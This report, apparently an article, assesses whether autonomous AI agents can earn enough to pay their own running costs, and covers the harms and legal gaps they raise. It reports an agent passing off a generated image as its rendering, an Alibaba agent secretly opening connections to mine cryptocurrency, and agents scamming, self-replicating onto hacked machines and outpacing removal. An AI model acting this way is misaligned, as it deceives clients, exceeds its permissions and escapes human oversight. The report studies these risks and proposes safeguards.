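Expected revenue averages good and bad outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of a $500 job counts as $50. Failed attempts are a separate cost because the agent pays for the model whether or not the work succeeds. They can be expensive in long jobs, where an early mistake spoils the later steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error.

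The paper cites two figures that make level 2 seem achievable. The AI company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model can run an agent for about $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous work. In a LinkedIn post, a developer named Benavides reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with those costs and earnings would have $32 a week left for hosting, tools, fees and failures. A server at $5 a day would cost $35 a week, so the agent would lose money.

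But the two figures describe different systems. MiniMax was advertising its own model, under settings it chose, and did not show that an agent running at that price could write posts that earn money. The blogging agent's costs are unknown and may have been well below $168, since writing 2,000 short posts need not take all week. The agent earned its income from one platform in one week, at about 10 cents a post, and the platform could stop paying for mass-produced writing at any time. People are also more likely to post about an agent that made $200 than about one that made nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that researchers lack a good test that measures an agent's income and costs together.

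### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the job platform Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis, and their average price was $632.60, with a median of $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

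In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave an early figure of 16.1%.) The researchers also capped what each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough estimate of profit. If a client pays the average price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, Fable 5's expected income per project is

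15.8% × $632.60 = about $100.

| Agent | Acceptable projects | Expected income per project | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Only Opus 4.8 would earn more than its cap, by about $3 a project. The researchers set the caps high enough for most projects to finish, so actual spending was lower and Fable 5 may have broken even too. But a few expensive projects raise the average price. If Fable 5 succeeded mainly on $200 projects, its expected income would be about $32 a project.

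The test is also easier than running a real freelance business. Each agent receives commissions without having to find clients, and the researchers excluded projects that involve talking to clients. Rejected work also doesn't hurt an agent's reputation, whereas a freelancer who delivered unacceptable work five times out of six would soon have no clients.

An agent could avoid this by delivering only its good work, but agents are poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated reviewer that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. So at least 65% of the projects the automated reviewer accepted were not good enough. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of the model. A client who opened both files would probably have refused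 to pay.

A sensible agent would also choose jobs that pay well and that it is likely to complete. In the first round of tests, the successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that took only $200 jobs of a kind it completed half the time would earn an average of $100 per job, twice the usual $50 cap.

Newer models should do better. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's September model as a fully capable AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the group's standard for an employee. Both findings can be true, because an agent can sell single jobs without being good enough to replace an employee.

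### Will clients still pay?

The same models let clients do small jobs themselves. A client who can get a product description from ChatGPT in a minute has little reason to pay an agent that would use a similar model. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. That range would include at least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year.

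Demand is growing for work that involves AI. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. These projects are harder for an agent to win because many clients want an expert.

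Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became weaker predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became a stronger one. An AI agent with no work history but a low price might be at less of a disadvantage in such a market, provided the platform let it open an account.

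### Trading

Trading seems like the easiest way for an AI agent to earn money because it requires no clients. Several groups have tested this by giving language models equal amounts of money and letting them trade without human approval.

The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances from its first season, in which six models traded crypto. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max turned $10,000 into $12,231, and GPT-5 finished with $4,126. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%. ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers a later series in which eight models traded American technology shares. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models bet real money on events such as elections and the weather. HKU Business School's *Testing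 AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models trading mainly currencies at live prices, but doesn't specify whether the money was real.

| Contest | Length | Starting money per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, crypto | Just over two weeks | $10,000 | Two of six made a profit; about 30% of all the money lost |
| Alpha Arena, shares | Four contests of two weeks | $10,000 per contest | Six of 32 results in profit; about a third of the money lost |
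| Prediction Arena, on the Kalshi exchange | 57 days | $10,000 | All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% |
| HKU, mainly currencies | Six weeks | $100,000 | From a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1% |

The models in Prediction Arena also traded on another exchange, Polymarket, for the last four weeks. They lost only 1.1% on average there, perhaps because they could choose from all its markets instead of a fixed list. Doing more research did not improve their results.

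An agent that trades on its forecasts can expect to profit only when they are more accurate than the market's prices. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. An agent that buys it after correctly estimating a 60% chance of rain can expect to get back what it paid, minus fees. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) cites evidence that leading models estimate probabilities about as well as the market does but still fail to break even.

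These contests were short, and when many models compete, one will often finish ahead by luck. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. ThinkAdvisor quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate supporting software. Azhang has a reason to say this, since his company is building a system to help people create trading agents, but the results of his own contest support the claim.

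The contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage. He added that once such strategies work, outsiders will not hear about them for a while, because trading on them pays better than attracting followers on X.

An agent with enough savings could cover its running costs from interest, without having to trade well or sell anything. At $1 an hour, a year of continuous work costs $8,760. An agent that earned 5% interest could pay this indefinitely from savings of about $175,000, but someone would first have to give it the money. Truth Terminal's fans gave it tokens worth far more than that.

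### Agents that must pay or stop

Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source program for running such agents, on 17 February 2026. Christopher explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) that an Automaton wakes at regular intervals, checks its wallet and looks for work. It spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. It can use stablecoins to buy servers and access to AI models from Wen's service, Conway Cloud, which requires no account or identification. Christopher notes that nobody had verified whether the service worked on a large scale.

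Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running within days, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview. He also said that he was adding server credit $1,000 at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He later wrote that he had bought more servers. He was vague about which agents made money, and suggested that the successful ones were keeping their methods secret. That is possible, but his credit card charges suggest that he was paying to keep the agents running.

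*Surviving as an AI Agent*, published by Tiphis, presents a report written by Fortune Cat, an agent that had spent more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Fortune Cat had about $7.61 of credit left, enough for less than eight hours at $1 an hour. It had started 371 worker agents, but none was still running. It recommends several ways to earn money, including articles and paid research, but gives no income figure and ends by asking readers for tips.

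The other agent, samiopenlife, reported in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* that it had a budget of $30 a day and made one sale, a bot it built for a client in its second week. It then tried five other ways to find readers or work. Two publishing sites closed its accounts, a third limited its posts, one job market for agents rejected all its bids, and another produced no jobs. Most of these obstacles had more to do with access to customers than with the quality of its work.

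The agent may have overstated its spending. On day 58, samiopenlife said someone else had set its budget at $15 a day, or $870 up to then. If the budget doubled after that, the total by day 79 would be about $1,500, and the $50 would still cover only about 3% of it. Nobody has checked either agent's account, and language models can produce false figures, but an agent asking for money has little reason to make up such poor results.

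### Customers, speculators and sponsors

Whether an agent earns enough to cover its costs depends on what counts as income. Suppose an agent costs $168 a week to run, and it receives $40 from customers, $100 from selling its own token and $28 from its operator. It can cover its costs, but only the $40 is payment for its work.

The $28 is a gift, and the agent stops when the operator loses interest. *Self-Sovereign Agent* requires an agent to manage without a fixed human sponsor, which rules out this kind of support. samiopenlife depended almost entirely on a sponsor, and many Automatons seem to have relied on Wen's server credit.

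The $100 is closer to money a start-up raises by selling shares. It can pay for months of computing, but the buyers hope to sell at a higher price, and new buyers may not appear. *Self-Sovereign Agent* acknowledges that most agents with their own wallets are fragile because they rely on a single source of income, typically launching joke tokens. The agents of Spore.fun were supposed to fund themselves this way, and all 13 descendants of the first one were gone within five months.

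### Companies that are agents

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, sees token sales as the main reason to combine AI with crypto. He predicts that "agentic companies", firms made entirely of software, will become a trillion-dollar class of investment (Ellis, 2026, *EigenLayer Founder Unveils Thesis on AI Agents Becoming Investable Companies*).

Kannan's argument starts from a real weakness of tokens. Founders usually control a project's website, code and customer accounts, so if they leave, the token holders may have a claim on nothing. The dispute over Aave's brand arose from the same weakness. Kannan proposes that an agent running code that investors can check should control all of these assets, so that a token could represent a share in a working business. He compares this to YouTube, which made publishing so cheap that millions of people tried it, and he expects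 most agentic companies to fail, as most videos do.

Kannan's company is building the infrastructure for such firms. Its main example is Sovra, an agent that draws cartoons and runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* describes Sovra as supporting itself and reinvesting its revenue, but gives no figures for income or costs and doesn't identify who pays.

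Even if the plan worked, the investors would own the business, so an agentic company would still have human owners, though no human managers. Control of a password is also weaker than ownership. samiopenlife lost its accounts because the publishing sites could close them, and a sealed password would not have prevented that.

Kannan expects most agents to fail, so a few unprofitable ones do not refute him, but the successful ones would have to earn enough to cover the losses of the rest. Suppose investors fund 10,000 agents for ten weeks at $168 a week each, a total of $16.8 million, and 1% of the agents survive. Each of the 100 survivors must then return $168,000 for the investors as a group to break even, which would take about a century at a surplus of $32 a week. The thesis therefore holds only if a few agents become very profitable, and no public accounts yet show one doing so from sales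 to customers.

### Cheaper models, more rivals

*Self-Sovereign Agent* responds to such doubts by arguing that an agent need not earn money constantly or be good at everything. It could specialize in one kind of job and run its model only when it had work. If keeping the agent idle on a small server cost $15 a week, a $200 commission would pay for 13 weeks, before subtracting the cost of doing the job.

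Falling costs also help, although a model's price per word fragment can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for each fragment it reads or writes. But it uses only a third as many fragments on coding tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At its highest setting, it costs about the same per task as Sol and scores slightly higher. It also matches Fable 5's coding score at less than half the cost, so a programming agent could cut its model bill by switching from Fable 5. On a broader set of tests, however, Astra's higher price outweighed the savings from using fewer fragments.

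The agent keeps those savings only if its competitors don't have them too. Suppose readers of a certain kind of blog bring in $200 a week in total. A single agent with weekly costs of $168 makes a profit of $32. If somebody launches an identical agent and the two share the readers equally, each takes in $100 and loses $68. If cheaper models then halve each agent's costs to $84, both can survive, but each makes only $16, half of what the first agent made alone when models were expensive. A third copy would reduce each agent's revenue to about $67, and all three would lose money.

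*Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that agents could push down freelancers' pay, because a program can be copied in minutes while a person takes years to train. The same competition would push down the agents' own earnings. An agent could protect its income with something its copies lack, such as loyal customers, exclusive data or a secret method. Loyal customers may be hard to win if buyers increasingly choose by price, as Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest. Secrecy would also make a successful agent hard for outsiders to find, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none exists.

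## What harm could an agent without an owner do, and who would answer for it?

Most of the agents that tried to cover their own costs ran short of money, which limited the harm they could do. A well-funded agent with no owner would be a bigger problem, because its victims would have nobody to sue. Marino and Juels argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency lets AI agents do harm in ways a bank account does not. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme.

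### What crypto adds to a mistake or a crime

Blockchain payments are normally final, so when the agent Lobstar Wilde sent away a large sum in tokens instead of a $100 tip, no company could cancel the payment. No company could have reversed a theft by the agent either.

Blockchain accounts also have no names on them, so investigators who follow the pyramid scheme's proceeds may find only an account address. The same anonymity could hide preparations for a crime. An agent that traded tokens to pay for a cyberattack would look like any other trader until the attack began, and companies would have no reason to refuse to rent it servers.

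The agent could also write its pyramid scheme as an immutable contract. Suppose the contract takes $100 from each new member, passes $80 to earlier members and sends $20 to the agent. After 1,000 people have joined, the members as a group have lost about $20,000, and the most recent members have lost the most. If the police shut down the agent's server, the contract will still accept new members and send $20 from each to the agent's wallet.

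Smart contracts can also help an agent hire criminals, because neither side has to trust the other to pay or deliver. Marino and Juels imagine the agent betting on the deaths of politicians and then publishing a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. The killer would not need to know who was paying or whether the payer was human.

But the contract could not pay until an oracle confirmed that someone had died. Allen and colleagues discuss oracles that refuse requests likely to help a crime. Such an oracle would have to check the contract's code as well as the question. A request to check whether a news article mentions a red balloon, for example, seems harmless unless the code shows what the answer will trigger. The screening would sometimes block honest users and miss criminals, and somebody could start an oracle that did no screening.

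An agent can cause harm even if nobody intends it to. Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek it as a step toward something else. Marino and Juels report that an agent under development at Alibaba opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent which keeps adjusting its methods to earn more could drift into spam or phishing if they pay better than honest work. The harm could also extend offline, because agents can already hire people for physical tasks through platforms such as RentaHuman. According to the paper, safety training should make such behavior less likely but would not rule it out.

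People already run pyramid schemes in smart contracts, so critics could say that AI agents would only be committing familiar crypto crimes. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work in far larger numbers than people, make mistakes of their own and take on goals that nobody gave them. These differences are a better reason to expect more harm than to expect a new kind of harm. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that the properties they describe have gaps, since stablecoin issuers can freeze balances and exchanges can often identify customers.

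### An agent that nobody can shut down

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that cannot be shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its test environment and copy itself. One reason the survey gives for taking this possibility seriously is that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

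None of the crypto agents described so far fits the definition, because a host could switch off each of them. A large group of copies with different hosts might come close. *Self-Sovereign Agent* presents this as a race, in which the group survives if

rate of new copies > rate of removal.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an agent, and each makes a new one every 20 days on average, which adds 50 a day. If hosts find and remove 10% of the copies each day, they delete 100, and the group shrinks. If they remove only 2%, they delete 20, and the group grows by 30 a day. So people could stop the copies without a central off switch, but many separate hosts would have to act quickly.

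The survey cites *RepliBench*, a set of tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Leading models did many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to outside machines, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. UK AISI says it tests these tasks one by one and does not test the whole process.

Models have since completed the whole process in laboratories. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported that open-weight models copied themselves onto deliberately vulnerable machines, and that some of the copies made further copies. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman (2026), found that stronger models could also do this in simplified tests.

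Both studies used easy conditions. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed some security steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control ran on a different machine.

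The models that Air and colleagues tested broke into machines instead of renting them, so they never faced the identity checks that had caused trouble in *RepliBench*. An agent that stole its computing power would not need to earn money to pay for hosting, which would make it more like the computer virus that Buterin described in 2014 than like a firm.

AI companies have changed how their safety rules treat a model's ability to replicate on its own. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could do this. The 2026 version no longer lists replication as a trigger for those safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

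### An economy that does not need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes a slower danger in which people lose influence as AI takes over more and more of the work, even though no AI system suddenly seizes control.

According to this argument, institutions serve people because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so people can bargain by quitting, striking or refusing to pay. If machines do the work and produce the tax revenue, companies and governments can do well while ignoring most people. Culture could change too. Ideas that left people unable to support themselves have tended to die out, but they could spread more easily in an economy that did not need people's work.

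Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. People with less income would have less influence over their government, which would have less reason to protect their income.

Suppose a furniture company takes in $10 million a year, spends $4 million on materials and $5 million on wages, and keeps $1 million as profit. It then replaces its entire staff, including the managers, with AI and robots that cost $1 million a year. Its profit rises to $5 million, which goes to the shareholders. The former staff get none of it unless they own shares or the government taxes the profit and shares it out. They have also lost their power to strike. So fully automated firms could create the danger even if they had ordinary owners.

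If the furniture company had no owners, no person would have a claim on the $5 million, and the company might spend it all on more machines. Ownerless firms would make the problem worse, because shareholders spend some of their money on things that other people sell, and a government can tax or imprison them. But existing companies have customers and capital, while no known agent has earned much from customers, so the problem is more likely to come from automation by companies with owners.

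*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario depend on one of two more familiar problems: AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they do not pursue what people want, or a small number of people end up with power. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, shareholders can use them to invest and keep their wealth and influence. On this view, the furniture company's shareholders should concern its former staff more than its software does.

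Defenders of the scenario reply that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the monarch's name, but the monarch has little say in how the government spends it. People who live on dividends also have more to lose if the government stops protecting their property, because they cannot fall back on wages. Critics of the comparison answer that kings lost their power through wars and revolutions, and that people who were losing control of their wealth would notice and fight back.

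DAOs partly support the defenders' case. The DAO's token holders owned its money but could not repair a known bug in time, whereas a company's shareholders can usually replace its managers or its software. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario on other grounds, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Who answers for the software

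The law treats an AI agent as software and generally holds the people who developed, deployed or operated it responsible. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the example of a lawsuit, filed after a teenager's suicide, that named a chatbot's developers as defendants but not the chatbot itself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims against the developers proceed.

This rule works for most agents with crypto wallets, because a known customer or company runs them. It is harder to apply when the deployer is anonymous or the agent has changed a lot since its release. Suppose an anonymous developer releases a trading agent that rewrites its own code and copies itself. Two years later, one of the copies cheats a retired teacher out of her savings. To win damages, she would have to find the developer and then show that he was responsible for a method the copy had developed without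 his input.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that a sealed agent spreads responsibility among model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside it or stop it. This overstates the problem, since hosts and model companies can cut an agent off. But they might not know that the agent was doing anything wrong, and making them pay for the teacher's losses would be harsh. In the Ooki DAO case, a regulator could sue the token holders as a group, but if an agent had no members, there would be no such group to sue.

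Financial regulation has a similar gap. Allen and colleagues explain that under 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency count as money transmitters, but people who only use it do not. Regulators therefore mostly act where people change crypto into ordinary money. An agent that keeps its own key and pays other agents directly may never make that exchange.

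In 2019, FinCEN extended the rules to services that hide the source of funds, which gave prosecutors their legal basis for charging Roman Storm of Tornado Cash. Their case depended on his running the service rather than writing its immutable contracts. If an agent starts, pays for and runs a service, it isn't clear whom prosecutors could charge as the operator.

### Proposed remedies

*Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes keeping liability on people who substantially help to deploy an agent or benefit from it, especially if they leave out required safeguards. A victim could then sue a large investor even if the developer had disappeared. It would be hard to decide who counts, because a company that sold the agent an hour of computing has benefited from it, and so has someone who made $50 on its token. A broad rule would punish suppliers who could not have known what their customer was doing. If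 liability depended only on profit, the rule could miss a developer who released the agent as an experiment and kept no share of its earnings.

Courts could also freeze or seize the agent's own money. This would help victims who cannot identify anyone to sue, but only if the agent holds enough tokens that somebody can freeze. If an agent with $3,000 in USDC causes losses of $100,000, its victims can recover at most 3 cents on the dollar.

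To make sure there is some money to claim, the law could give agents a limited legal personality, much as it does with companies. A court could then fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or put up a bond. Legal personality would not give the agent human rights. The main objection, which *Self-Sovereign Agent* itself raises, is that people could use the agent to avoid liability. A fraudster could give an agent $1,000, take the profits out as they came in, and leave victims to sue an agent with almost nothing. The paper therefore proposes that the people behind the agent remain liable as well. Wyoming's natural-person clause takes the opposite approach by requiring a DAO company to dissolve if no human controls it.

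Other proposals try to limit the damage beforehand. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps and circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent if its behavior suddenly changes. For example, a wallet could stop paying if an agent that usually spends $50 a day spent $500 in an hour. But someone has to build these limits into the wallet, and an agent with an ordinary private key can open other wallets that lack them. Even if every wallet had a cap of $200 a day, an agent with 100 wallets could spend $20,000 a day.

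Marino and Juels also propose testing agents before release for a tendency to create scams or hide payments, and building a kill switch into the contracts that agents deploy. They suggest that stablecoin issuers could require a person to approve unusual payments, perhaps through a fingerprint or face check on a phone. They recognize that an agent might trick that person into approving a payment without checking it. They warn that the blockchain community will resist these controls unless narrowly targeted.

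Registration would make it easier to find out which agent did what. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, sets up public registries for agents' identities, abilities and reputations. Allen and colleagues point out that putting a claim on a blockchain does not make it true, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. An agent with a bad record could also register again under a new address, or never register.

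The registries could be more useful if a language model inspected each agent's private code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model would look for security flaws and hidden functions, and the TEE would sign the model's verdict together with the code's hash. Customers could then check, without seeing the code, that an agent was running the approved version. Researchers still have to find out how easily a dishonest developer could get malicious code past the model.

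*Self-Sovereign Agent* also recommends watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, making fully automated transactions more costly, and requiring proof that a customer is human in sensitive situations. These measures would inconvenience honest agents too. The paper predicts that tighter control would make ownerless agents rarer but not eliminate them, because someone motivated by ideology or malice might still launch one anonymously. Having fewer agents would usually reduce harm, but less reliably if a single agent could copy itself faster than people removed the copies.
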